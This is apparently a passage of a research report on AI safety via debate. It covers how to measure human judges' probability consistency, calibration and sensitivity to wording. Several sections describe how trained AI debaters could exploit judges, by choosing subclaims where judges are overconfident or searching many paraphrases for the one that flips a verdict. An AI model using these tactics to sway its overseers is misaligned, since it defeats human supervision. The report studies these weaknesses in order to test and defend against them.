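Telling judges that probabilities must add up is probably not enough. The instructions in the Stanford experiment explained that giving a student a 35% chance of one major also meant giving a 65% chance of some other major. Nearly everyone's totals were still too high. More thorough training might work better, but the forecaster training that Irving and Askell cite improved the accuracy of single forecasts, which doesn't guarantee consistency between a whole and its parts.

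Asking for frequencies may help a little. Tversky and Koehler reported less subadditivity when people estimated how often something happens than when they gave a probability. But Costello and Watts found little difference in logically impossible judgments about "and" and "or" statements between people who estimated a probability and people who imagined 100 days and estimated a frequency. Changing the format takes no extra work, so a pilot study could include both.

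A designer could make the total always come out right by showing judges all the parts and having them divide 100 points among those parts. The debater's choice of split could still affect the result, however. Fox and Clemen found in 2005 that people tend towards equal shares when they are asked to divide probability among listed possibilities. A judge who knows nothing about the code might give the retry code 50 points when the alternative is "everything else", and about 12 when the list has eight entries. The experimenter should therefore compare the points the same part receives under different splits.

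The noise model also suggests a statistical correction. If the average judgment is p and the noise level is d, the corrected probability is

(p − d) / (1 − 2d)

In the worked case, this turns 0.14 back into 0.05, and the four parts again add up to 0.20. Costello and Watts raise the possibility of estimating d for each person from the combinations in which some noise remains. But individual values of those combinations had a standard deviation of about 29 points, so an estimate of a person's d from one combination and nine pairs of events would have a standard error of up to about 10 points, too imprecise to correct that person's answers.

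Corrected averages from large groups would be more reliable than corrected individual answers, provided that the group's d comes from the same kind of question. Correcting an individual answer can give an impossible probability. With d = 0.1, for example, a judge's answer of 5% becomes about −6%. The correction also magnifies chance variation. At d = 0.25 the variation doubles, so the experimenter needs four times as many judges for the same precision.

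Debaters trained against corrected judgments would also have an incentive to find questions on which the correction fails. If the correction assumes d = 0.1 but some kind of evidence raises the real value to 0.2, each part with a true probability of 5% gets a corrected figure of about 16%, and Alice's four-part split again makes the total much too high. A designer who uses the correction should therefore repeat the test on new splits from debaters trained against the correction.

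## Measuring calibration on subclaims

A judge is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims she gives an 80% chance turn out true 80% of the time. Her probabilities can add up correctly without being calibrated. A judge who gives each of 100 subclaims a 90% chance of being true, and each of their denials a 10% chance, is consistent, but she is overconfident if only 70 of the subclaims are true.

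### Whose probabilities the protocols use

Before measuring a judge's calibration, a designer should check whether the protocol uses the judge's confidence at all. Doubly-efficient debate does not use it. In the caffeine example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the share of raters who call a study flawed has to be close to Alice's 3/4, but nobody asks the raters how sure they are. Their confidence could be very different from the vote share. If every rater is 75% sure that the study is flawed and votes accordingly, they all vote yes and Alice loses. A designer who can't collect thousands of votes therefore can't use a few raters' stated confidence instead.

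In prover-estimator debate, the judge's verdict settles the last round. Under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover then receives

A × (O − p)

where p is the estimator's probability for the final subclaim and O is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. A is the prover's bet: 1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she thinks it is about right. If p is 0.95 and she bets that it is too high, she gains 0.95 when the judge rejects the subclaim and loses 0.05 when the judge accepts it. She breaks even if judges reject 5% of such subclaims. The estimator's safest probability is therefore the rate at which judges accept the subclaim, even if that differs from how often it is true.

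The judge's own confidence matters only when a designer makes use of it, or when the judge has to weigh several uncertain subclaims in a prose debate and so relies on her own sense of how likely each one is. Designers can use confidence to weight votes, as Carro and colleagues did. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether developers could also give less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

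### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A person gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. Suppose a judge gives the probability f_k to n_k of N claims, and a share o_k of those are true. If o is the share of all N claims that are true, then

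Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first part is calibration error, and the second is resolution, which measures how well the judge's probabilities separate claims that are usually true from claims that are usually false. The third depends only on the mix of true and false claims, so the judge cannot affect it.

Suppose a judge rates 200 subclaims with the following results (all numbers are illustrative).

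| Stated probability | Subclaims | True | Share true | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Of the 200 subclaims, 156 (78%) are true. The calibration error is 0.003, the resolution is 0.013 and the uncertainty is 0.172, so the Brier score is 0.161. Someone who answered 78% for every subclaim would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a judge, because her answers wouldn't distinguish true subclaims from false ones. Her resolution would be zero and her Brier score would be worse, at 0.172. A study that reports calibration should therefore also report resolution.

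The two faults also need different remedies. A designer with enough data can correct the judge's calibration by treating her 0.95 as 0.88. This relabelling won't improve her resolution, because it can't separate the 12 false subclaims in the bottom row from the 88 true ones.

### Why small samples make judges look worse

Many studies report the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated probability, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. The judge in the table has an ECE of 0.045.

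This measure is biased upwards in small samples because chance differences in either direction count as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives 90% to ten claims. Nine should be true, but often eight or ten will be, and either result gives a gap of 0.1. On average the gap is about 0.07. With 100 claims it falls to about 0.024, and with 1,000 to about 0.008. More bins make the bias worse because each bin holds fewer claims, but very few bins can hide real errors, because overconfidence on some claims cancels underconfidence on others in the same bin.

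A perfectly calibrated judge who used the three probabilities in the table equally often would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, so 0.045 is weak evidence of a problem. The bottom row is much stronger evidence, because if the judge's 95% were accurate, there would be less than a 1% chance of 12 or more of those 100 subclaims being false.

An experimenter can estimate how much of an ECE is due to chance by simulating a calibrated judge. A computer draws a random outcome for each answer using the stated probability, then calculates the ECE of the simulated data. After a thousand repetitions, the experimenter can see whether the real ECE is unusually high for a calibrated judge. The Brier score is safer for comparing two groups of judges on the same questions, because it doesn't depend on bins and chance doesn't bias it upward.

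The number of answers can also overstate how much evidence a study has. If 40 judges each rate the same 25 subclaims, the study has 1,000 answers but only 25 outcomes. One plausible subclaim that turns out to be false can produce 40 confident mistakes. The experimenter should therefore calculate margins of error by resampling both whole questions and judges, instead of treating the 1,000 answers as independent.

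### Are people overconfident?

Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed the early research in 1982 and found that people were usually overconfident on moderately or very difficult general-knowledge questions. In one early experiment, people who said they were certain how to spell a word were right about 80% of the time. On easy questions, people were often more accurate than they thought. Psychologists call this difference the hard-easy effect.

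Some apparent miscalibration may be a statistical artefact. Suppose people have an 80% chance of being right on every question but, through random variation, report 70%, 80% or 90% confidence. They will be right on 80% of the answers they give with 90% confidence, which looks like overconfidence, and on 80% of those they give with 70% confidence, which looks like underconfidence. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that this kind of random error can make the same data show overconfidence when researchers group answers by stated confidence and underconfidence when they group them by how often people are right.

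Peter Juslin argued that the choice of questions was also to blame. Researchers tend to pick interesting questions, many of which are interesting because the obvious answer is wrong. In 2000 Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed experiments with two-choice general-knowledge questions. They found a difference between selected and representative questions that difficulty alone didn't explain. The hard-easy effect nearly disappeared once they allowed for features of the data such as the limits of the confidence scale. On a two-choice question, for example, confidence can't sensibly go below 50%, so people who are just guessing can err only towards overconfidence.

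In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues tried to separate the real effects from the artefacts. They still found some overall overconfidence, but little on two-choice questions. Overconfidence varied more with the subject of the questions than with their difficulty, and some people were consistently more overconfident than others.

This is fairly reassuring for ordinary questions but less so for debate, because debaters trained to win have a much stronger incentive than any psychologist to find questions whose obvious answer is wrong. If Juslin is right, judges could be well calibrated on naturally occurring questions and badly overconfident on the ones debaters select.

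Some professionals are very well calibrated. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Physicians in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead did far worse. Of the patients to whom they gave nearly a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about one in five had it. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether it rained, while a judge of AI research may never learn whether a subclaim was true.

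Training with feedback helps, but the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with feedback after every session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in the forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community. A short course should therefore help somewhat, but designers should test the judges again on the kind of subclaim they will face.

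### Calibration in debate experiments

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed results. Judges gave a probability for each answer at every turn. The conditions favoured good calibration, because judges saw the correct answer after each debate and a leaderboard ranked them by a logarithmic score that rewarded honest probabilities.

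| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE of final judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Debate between AI systems | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with an AI system | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Chance probably accounts for part of these figures. If the answers were spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an average ECE of about 0.06 with 154 sessions and 0.07 with 96. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 0.11 and 0.17, so debate between people may well have improved calibration.

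In every condition, judges who were 90% to 100% confident were overconfident. In debates between people, answers given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. That is only four percentage points above the overall accuracy of 84%, so high confidence was only a weak sign that a verdict was right.

Faulty reference answers may explain some of this. The debaters rated 10% of the questions as totally ambiguous and thought the official answer was wrong on another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an excellent judge would score about 92.5%. Testing whether judges are right 99% of the time when they report 99% confidence requires reference answers that are wrong much less than 1% of the time.

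Rahman and colleagues also found that judges were better calibrated with debate (Brier score 0.231) than with consultancy (0.335). Judges were overconfident in both, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after the session, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0 points and debate by 9.9.

Neither Brier score is good. The judges' debate score of 0.231 is worse than the 0.210 they would have got by giving every verdict a confidence of 70%, their overall accuracy. Their consultancy score of 0.335 is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. The judges in the earlier study also did worse than a constant confidence would have. Their average logarithmic score in debates between people, without the penalty for long debates, was about −0.76, whereas giving every verdict a confidence of 84% would have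 scored about −0.63.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the poor Brier scores. Rahman and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 100, and some judges gave initial ratings below 40. On a true-or-false question, a judge who thinks her answer is less than 50% likely to be right should switch answers, so those judges probably weren't reporting probabilities. Carro and colleagues used a similar scale, with 0 labelled "not at all confident". Asking "What is the probability that this subclaim is true?" would avoid the problem.

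Other results are more encouraging. Carro and colleagues found that judges' highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than their less confident ones. Khan and colleagues found that calibration varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy, where results varied widely when the consultant defended the wrong answer. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the trained and selected judges in the Khan study as reasonably calibrated, or at least not overconfident.

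None of these experiments measured calibration on separate subclaims, where a much smaller error can matter.

### How small errors compound

Suppose an argument depends on 20 independent subclaims, all of which must be true, and a judge assigns each a 95% probability when such subclaims are true only 90% of the time. By the judge's estimates, the argument has a 36% chance of being sound (0.95^20), but the real chance is 12% (0.90^20). An error of five percentage points on each subclaim makes the argument look about three times as likely to be sound as it is.

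The effect is just as serious when the judge is nearly certain. If she gives each subclaim a 99.9% probability of being true and the true rate is 99%, an argument with 100 subclaims appears to have a 90% chance of being sound but has a 37% chance. The ECE would be 0.009, which most published studies are far too small to detect.

A majority rule would remove almost all of this effect, as in the earlier stability example. A designer should therefore apply the actual combining rule to the judges' measured errors before deciding how much miscalibration is acceptable.

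### When a debater picks the subclaim

A judge who is calibrated on average has little protection against an opponent who chooses the question. Suppose she gives 95% to each of 1,000 subclaims about payment code, and 950 are true. She is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But 100 of the subclaims concern retries, and only 50 of those are true. An opponent who chooses a subclaim about retries can therefore exploit her 95% confidence where only half the subclaims are true.

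A debater can exploit this only if he knows something that the judge's stated probability doesn't reflect. If he sees only that probability, choosing the subclaims with the highest ratings won't help him against a calibrated judge, because the claims she rates at 95% are true 95% of the time. He gains by noticing that the claim concerns retries, or that the evidence for it comes from a misleading comment in the code.

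Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave this kind of test a general form in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021). Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a close variant in their proof for prover-estimator debate. For a yes-or-no question x, let h(x) be the stated probability and z the answer, 1 or 0. A test f looks at all three and returns a number between −1 and 1. The stated probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, within a margin δ, if every test in a chosen set F satisfies

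|E[f(x, z, h(x)) with the true z] − E[f(x, z, h(x)) with z drawn at random from h(x)]| < δ

E is the average over the distribution of questions. The tester sees either the real answers or answers that a computer generated from the stated probabilities, and can't tell which.

For the retry example, let f equal z when the subclaim concerns retries and 0 otherwise. True retry claims make up 50 of the 1,000 subclaims, so the first average is 0.05. The made-up answers would give about 95 true retry claims, so the second average is 0.095. The difference is 0.045, so a designer who had set δ at 0.05 would pass the judge despite an error of 45 percentage points on retries.

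The judge passes because retries are rare in this sample. If a debater raises their share to half of the questions, the difference increases to 0.225. The designer should therefore run the test on questions from the induced distribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do the equivalent in their proof. They use the distribution that the two debaters' strategies produce in each round, and their tests include the prover's choice of subclaim and her bet on the direction of the error.

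The proof constructs an estimator that passes every such test. It starts by giving equal probability to every possible set of answers. Whenever a test can distinguish these probabilities from the truth by δ or more, the construction shifts them to remove the difference. For q subclaims, this takes a number of shifts at most proportional to 2^q/δ². Nobody can run the procedure, because it requires the true answers, but it proves that a suitable estimator exists. No comparable proof covers human judges, so a designer has to test them.

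### Running the test

The simplest approach is to group subclaims, for example by topic, type of evidence, length or position in the argument, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. The experimenter must choose the groups before seeing the results, because some groups will look miscalibrated by chance. If a perfectly calibrated judge assigns 90% confidence to each of 500 subclaims, and these are split into 20 groups of 25, the worst group will typically appear about 11 points overconfident.

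The experimenter should also compare the subclaims that debaters picked with others drawn at random from the same decompositions. Suppose, for illustration, that judges assign both sets an average probability of 92%, but 91% of the random subclaims are true and only 80% of the picked ones are. The judges would pass an ordinary calibration study, even though the debaters have found subclaims on which they are overconfident by 12 points. The experimenter should therefore use the result for the picked subclaims in the combining rule.

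Fixed groups can only reveal weaknesses that the experimenter has thought of. To find others, the experimenter can let trained debaters bet against the judge. The debater sees the subclaim and the judge's probability p, then bets that p is too high or too low, or declines to bet. Each bet pays A × (z − p), where z is the reference answer and A is positive for a bet that p is too low, negative for a bet that p is too high, and zero for no bet. The last round of prover-estimator debate uses the same formula, but with the verdict in place of the reference answer. If the judge's probabilities are right given everything the debater knows, no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

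With 200 bets on different subclaims that judges rated at about 90%, the average profit has a standard error of about 0.02. An average profit of 0.08 would be clear evidence that the debater can predict the judge's errors. The experimenter can then check what the subclaims in the winning bets have in common.

The debaters can practise on one set of subclaims, with feedback, but the experimenter should count only their bets on a new set. Otherwise a debater could profit by remembering answers. If these debaters fail to profit, stronger ones still might, because they may notice patterns that these missed. So the experimenter should repeat the betting whenever the debaters improve.

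## Measuring sensitivity to rewording and small changes

A debater who has picked a subclaim also decides how to word it, how much to write and what the judge reads first. If these choices can change the verdict, the debater can win without having the better case. An experimenter can test for this by changing only one feature of an item and recording whether the verdict changes.

### Three kinds of change

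A rewording keeps the meaning of a statement, so a good judge should give both versions the same verdict. For example, "The program saves the payment's ID before it contacts the card network" might become "The program contacts the card network after it saves the payment's ID".

A change in presentation keeps the claims but alters their order, the side that makes them, the speaker's label or the length of the text. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. If both debaters are copies of the same model, the speaker's label is no evidence of who is right, so a good judge ignores it.

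Unlike the other two kinds of change, a change in evidence should affect a good judge's confidence, and by a proportionate amount. If a log shows the right order in nine test runs out of ten instead of all ten, she should become less confident. A study needs some changes of this kind because a judge who answered yes to everything would score perfectly on the other two.

Rewording and presentation tests measure how far a judge's answer to a single question moves. They don't directly measure stability, which limits how far the conclusion's probability moves when the subclaims' probabilities move. The tests measure the size of the disturbance that enters the argument, which is the judges' half of the K-Lipschitz condition. They measure even this half incompletely, because the condition depends on the largest gap on any question, and an experiment samples only some questions.

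Changing the evidence comes closer to testing stability when the judge weighs several subclaims herself. But experimenters usually change one item at a time, and stability covers every combination of changes. In the earlier example of eleven subclaims that must all hold, reducing one subclaim's probability from 1 to 0.95 lowers the conclusion's probability by 5 percentage points, and reducing all eleven lowers it by 43. Changing one item at a time may even have no effect. In the earlier example where two thirds of a field's papers support a claim, no single flawed paper would change the majority, but enough of them together would.

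### Framing effects

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the options described how many people would be saved, 28% chose the gamble. When equivalent options described how many would die, 78% chose it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, repeated the experiment using similar problems. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%. The researchers asked half the participants to consider other ways of describing the case and made them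 wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the framing effect was no smaller. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects.

Most framing effects on moral judgment are probably weaker than this. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In studies that gave each wording to a different group, they found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve and the cut-off for a yes is in the middle, an effect of 0.22 changes the yes rate by about 9 percentage points, and an effect of 0.50 changes it by about 20.

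*Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* tested different descriptions of the Tulsa Race Massacre and found no effect of framing alone, but did find one among participants who already knew about the event. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that better-informed judges are less sensitive to wording.

Wording may matter much less for many leaf questions, such as one about twenty lines of code, because they have an agreed answer and moral dilemmas don't. But the studies of philosophers give little reason to expect expertise or a short pause to remove whatever effect there is.

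### Order and other changes in presentation

Order effects also appear in people with relevant training. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar order effects in philosophers and two comparison groups. Their later experiment used the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person. Participants rated both diverting the boxcar onto one person and pushing someone in front of it. When they rated diverting first, 24% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45% when they rated pushing first.

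The effect of order can depend heavily on the item. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), participants decided two applications, one involving MS and the other depression. They tended to grant the MS application when they saw it first and refuse it when they saw it second. They tended to refuse the depression application in either position, so an experimenter who tested only that case would have concluded that order hardly matters.

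Survey researchers have long known of similar effects. In a 1948 American poll, a little over a third of respondents would let communist reporters work in the United States when that question came first. Almost three quarters would when it came after a question about letting American reporters work in communist countries. Asking about American reporters first may have reminded people of a principle of fairness, so the comparison shows that answers depend on order but doesn't show which answer is better.

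People can also judge claims differently when they see them side by side than when they see them separately. *Moral preference reversals* reports this effect for moral dilemmas across six studies with 719 participants in total. When people considered each act alone, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few, but when they compared the two acts, they judged the indirect killing to be worse. A debate protocol that shows the judge both debaters' claims at once may therefore produce different verdicts from one that shows a single claim.

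It is hard to predict whether speaking first or second will help a debater. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports recency effects, in which later information counts for more. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), whose judges were given personas, found that debating in turns favoured the second speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people judging detective debates instead chose the first speaker about 60% of the time, but each story had a fixed speaking order. Showing every debate in both orders would reveal whether position made the difference.

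The same experiment shows roughly how far a debater's style can move judges. Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that side had the rewritten speeches, and 50% when the other side had them. This 17-point difference is about twice the reported average shift of 8.6 points because the average shift is measured from the midpoint between the two rates. None of the four kinds of rewriting had a significant effect by itself. Their estimated effects ranged from 7 to 11 points, so the study can't show whether jargon, for example, sways judges more than length does.

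Only 30% of participants identified the rewritten side. Those who did chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the tactics may protect people, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so participants may instead have been quicker to find fault with the side they had just rejected.

### How often people disagree with themselves

Some verdicts change when nothing about the item has changed. This retest noise is the baseline for every other measurement.

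In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate the same six moral dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Between sessions, 14% of the ratings crossed the scale's midpoint. The figure ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and more than half of the participants crossed the midpoint at least once. If the researchers had reworded the dilemmas between sessions without measuring how often ratings change when the wording stays the same, they might have attributed all 14% to the rewording.

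Experts making factual judgments also change their minds. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". The examiners repeated 69% of their match decisions on comparisons they rated as difficult, compared with 92% on the rest. A designer therefore can't use retest noise measured on easier items as an estimate for harder ones.

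Repeating a judgment can also help separate random mistakes from systematic ones. The examiners wrongly ruled out 226 true matches in the first test. In the retest they made the same mistake on 30% of them, so asking the same person again would have exposed the other 70%. A different examiner would have repeated only an estimated 19% of the mistakes.

Noise audits, which Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in their 2021 book *Noise*, usually measure how much different people disagree about the same case. In one audit, underwriters at an insurance company priced the same cases independently. The premiums set by two underwriters typically differed by 55% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%. The 55% combines lasting differences between underwriters with variation in each underwriter's own judgment. Only the second, which the book calls occasion noise, is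 retest noise. An experimenter who used disagreement between judges as the baseline would set it too high and might miss a real effect of wording.

The rate at which judges disagree with their own earlier decisions can be close to the rate at which they disagree with one another. When fingerprint examiners compared prints from different fingers, they disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another.

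### Building the test

The experimenter starts with leaf questions saved from debates and writes a second version of each. At least three readers who will not act as judges should look for any situation in which one version is true and the other false. They shouldn't know which side the rewording is meant to help.

This check catches differences that a writer may miss. If the payment claim were reworded as "The program contacts the card network only after it saves the payment's ID", a careful reader might object that the new version would still be true if the program never contacted the network. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, varied whether people judged acts as "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words have similar meanings, but an act can be forbidden without being wrong. Even in the disease problem,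 it is open to dispute whether the two wordings are equivalent. David Mandel reported in 2014 that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the framing effect disappeared when the options said "exactly".

The experimenter should also include some pairs with small real differences, to test whether the readers notice them. The experimenter should group pairs that fail the check with the changes in evidence. Removing them after seeing the verdicts would let the experimenter choose the result.

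Judges then answer all the items, and answer them again at least a week later. For each judge, a computer randomly picks half of the items to reword and repeats the others exactly. Across judges, half of the exact repeats should use the original version both times and half should use the new version both times, because one version may be noisier than the other.

Memory could distort the comparison. Judges are more likely to recognise an item when it is repeated word for word, and if they then repeat their old answer, retest noise will look too low and the effect of wording too high. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names to make recognition less likely, so their repeated items weren't strictly identical. Placing other items between the repeats also helps. At the end, the experimenter can ask the judges which items they recognised and check whether excluding those items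 changes the result.

A longer interval between tests may not make much difference. In a study by Ulery and colleagues, fingerprint examiners repeated 92.2% of their decisions about whether a print was good enough to identify someone when retested within days, and 89.7% when retested after seven months.

### A worked case

Suppose 50 judges each answer 40 items twice, with 20 items reworded the second time and 20 repeated unchanged. They change 140 of the 1,000 verdicts on reworded items, or 14%, and 90 of the 1,000 verdicts on identical items, or 9%. Wording sensitivity, the excess over retest noise, is 5 percentage points.

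If all the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from 2.2 to 7.8. But each judge and each item contributes many verdicts, so the experimenter should resample both judges and items. If this doubles the variance, the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9. With only 200 verdicts of each kind, the interval would run from −1.2 to 11.2 even if the verdicts were independent, and the study couldn't show that wording matters.

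Five points sounds small, but it can conceal large effects. Let p be the probability that a judge says yes to one version of an item, and q the probability that she says yes to the other. If she doesn't remember her first answer, she changes her verdict after a rewording with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). On an exact repeat, averaged over the two versions, the probability is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference between them simplifies to

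wording sensitivity = average of (p − q)²

The typical (root-mean-square) shift is 22 percentage points, since the square root of 0.05 is 0.22. The confidence interval of 0.022 to 0.078 corresponds to shifts of 15 to 28 points.

Different patterns can produce the same 5 points. Rewording might completely reverse one verdict in twenty and leave the rest unchanged, or it might move a fifth of the verdicts from a 25% chance of yes to 75%. The experimenter needs several judges for every item to tell these patterns apart, and should report results by item.

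The direction of the changes also matters, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If 70 verdicts move towards Alice and 70 towards Bob, the overall yes rate stays the same, and a study that gave each version to different people and compared the totals would find no difference. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such comparisons can't by themselves show the extent of framing effects. Experimenters can count the changes in each direction separately, as Carro and colleagues did when they recorded both the judges a debate corrected and those it misled.

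Comparisons between groups are still useful, because doubly-efficient debate depends on the rate of yes answers across a whole pool of judges. If the experimenter randomly assigns the versions in the first session, those answers provide the comparison without extra participants. Judges should state a probability as well as a verdict. *Reliable but not home free?* (Andow, 2016) argues that framing can be a problem even if people mostly keep the same intuitions, since it may still affect how strongly they hold them.

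### Measuring the response to evidence

Testing whether judges respond in proportion to evidence requires items with a known right answer. Suppose half of a set of programs are faulty, and an automatic test raises an alarm on 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the sound ones. The judge sees the results of several independent runs of the test on one program. The right answer depends only on the number of alarms minus the number of passes.

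| Alarms minus passes | Correct probability of a fault | Average judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6% | 16% |
| −1 | 20% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% |

The comparison is easier in log-odds, or ln(p/(1 − p)), because each extra alarm should then add the same amount, here 1.39. The judges add about 0.83 per alarm, so a line through their answers plotted against the correct ones has a slope of 0.6. A slope of 1 would mean that they respond to the evidence by the right amount, a slope below 1 too little, and a slope above 1 too much.

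People often respond too little to evidence in these tasks. In an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it with replacement, and 8 are red. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically answer between 70% and 80%. An answer of 75% corresponds to a slope of about 0.3.

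The slope also converts the effect of wording into units of evidence. If a rewording raises the judged probability of a fault from 50% to 60%, it adds 0.41 to the log-odds, which is about the effect of half an alarm for the judges in the table. A debater who could add that much to each of several arguments would have a substantial advantage.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the experimenter can use logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a yes rises as the evidence gets stronger. A steep slope here is not a sign of overreaction, because a perfectly rational judge who says yes whenever a fault is more likely than not will switch abruptly from no to yes at 50%. To check whether a judge's confidence is in proportion to the evidence, the experimenter has to ask for probabilities.

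A single slope can also hide a jump in judges' responses. Judges may treat ten successful runs out of ten as proof and nine out of ten as failure, while hardly distinguishing nine from six. Testing closely spaced levels of evidence would reveal such a jump. The experimenter can relate the result to stability by varying the stated probabilities of several subclaims together and recording the judged probability of the conclusion. In the main theorem for prover-estimator debate, the conclusion's probability may change by at most half as much as the subclaims' probabilities, whichever combination of them changes.

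### From the average wording to the worst

So far the test has used one rewording per item, but a debater can try many and submit the best. Suppose each rewording has an independent 8% chance of reversing the verdict beyond retest noise. The chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.92²⁰ = 0.81

A study would report 8%, while a debater who could tell in advance which wording would work would succeed 81% of the time.

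Real rewordings are not independent, because judgments on some items are much easier to change than on others. As an illustration, the same average of 8% can arise in several ways.

| Chance that one rewording reverses the verdict | Items on which at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|
| 8% for every item | 81% |
| 16% for half the items, none for the others | 48% |
| 80% for a tenth of the items, none for the others | 10% |

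The fingerprint data suggest that unstable decisions are concentrated on certain pairs of prints. When Ulery and colleagues retested examiners on 389 pairs from the same finger, decisions about whether they could declare a match changed on 46 pairs. Among the 257 pairs on which examiners had originally been unanimous, decisions changed on 2. If leaf questions are similar, 20 rewordings might succeed on far fewer than 81% of them, although a debater who can also choose the question will look for borderline ones.

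Rewordings of one item also resemble each other. Twenty paraphrases from the same language model may share the same tone and sentence structure, and if one fails the others probably will too, so trying all 20 is a narrower search than it appears. The experimenter should ask for versions that differ in style, such as plain and technical, short and long, or confident and hesitant, and measure how often several succeed on the same item.

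A search with human judges is expensive because most candidates need many verdicts. Models can reduce the number of candidates that people must judge, as in the detective study, where six AI judges screened the rewritten debates. The experimenter should also show people a random sample of the versions that the models found unpersuasive, to check that the screen predicts human reactions. If these versions shift human verdicts as much as the ones that the models found persuasive, the screen is no better than choosing candidates at random.

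The most successful wordings then need to be tested on new judges. Suppose the experimenter shows 16 wordings to 25 people each, and every wording has a true yes rate of 50%. The most successful will appear about 18 points better than average by luck. The same problem arises with a single judge's verdict. If retest noise is 9%, showing her the identical item 20 more times would produce at least one changed verdict 85% of the time, assuming she remembered none of her answers. Testing 400 new people, with half reading the original and half the winning version, would measure the real shift to within about 10 points.

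Debaters already search in a similar way. Khan and colleagues made some of their AI debaters more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and submit the one that a model rated highest. Recchia and colleagues report that judges in that study agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Those consultants could change the content of their arguments as well as the wording, so the result doesn't show how much wording alone can sway judges.

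To estimate how much more a larger search would shift judges' answers, the experimenter can repeat the search with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidate paraphrases per item and test each winner on new judges. If the shift levels off after 16, more paraphrases of the same kind will probably add little. If it is still growing at 64, a debater trained on thousands of debates is likely to find wordings that work better than any in the study.

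## Testing whether errors on separate pieces of evidence are independent

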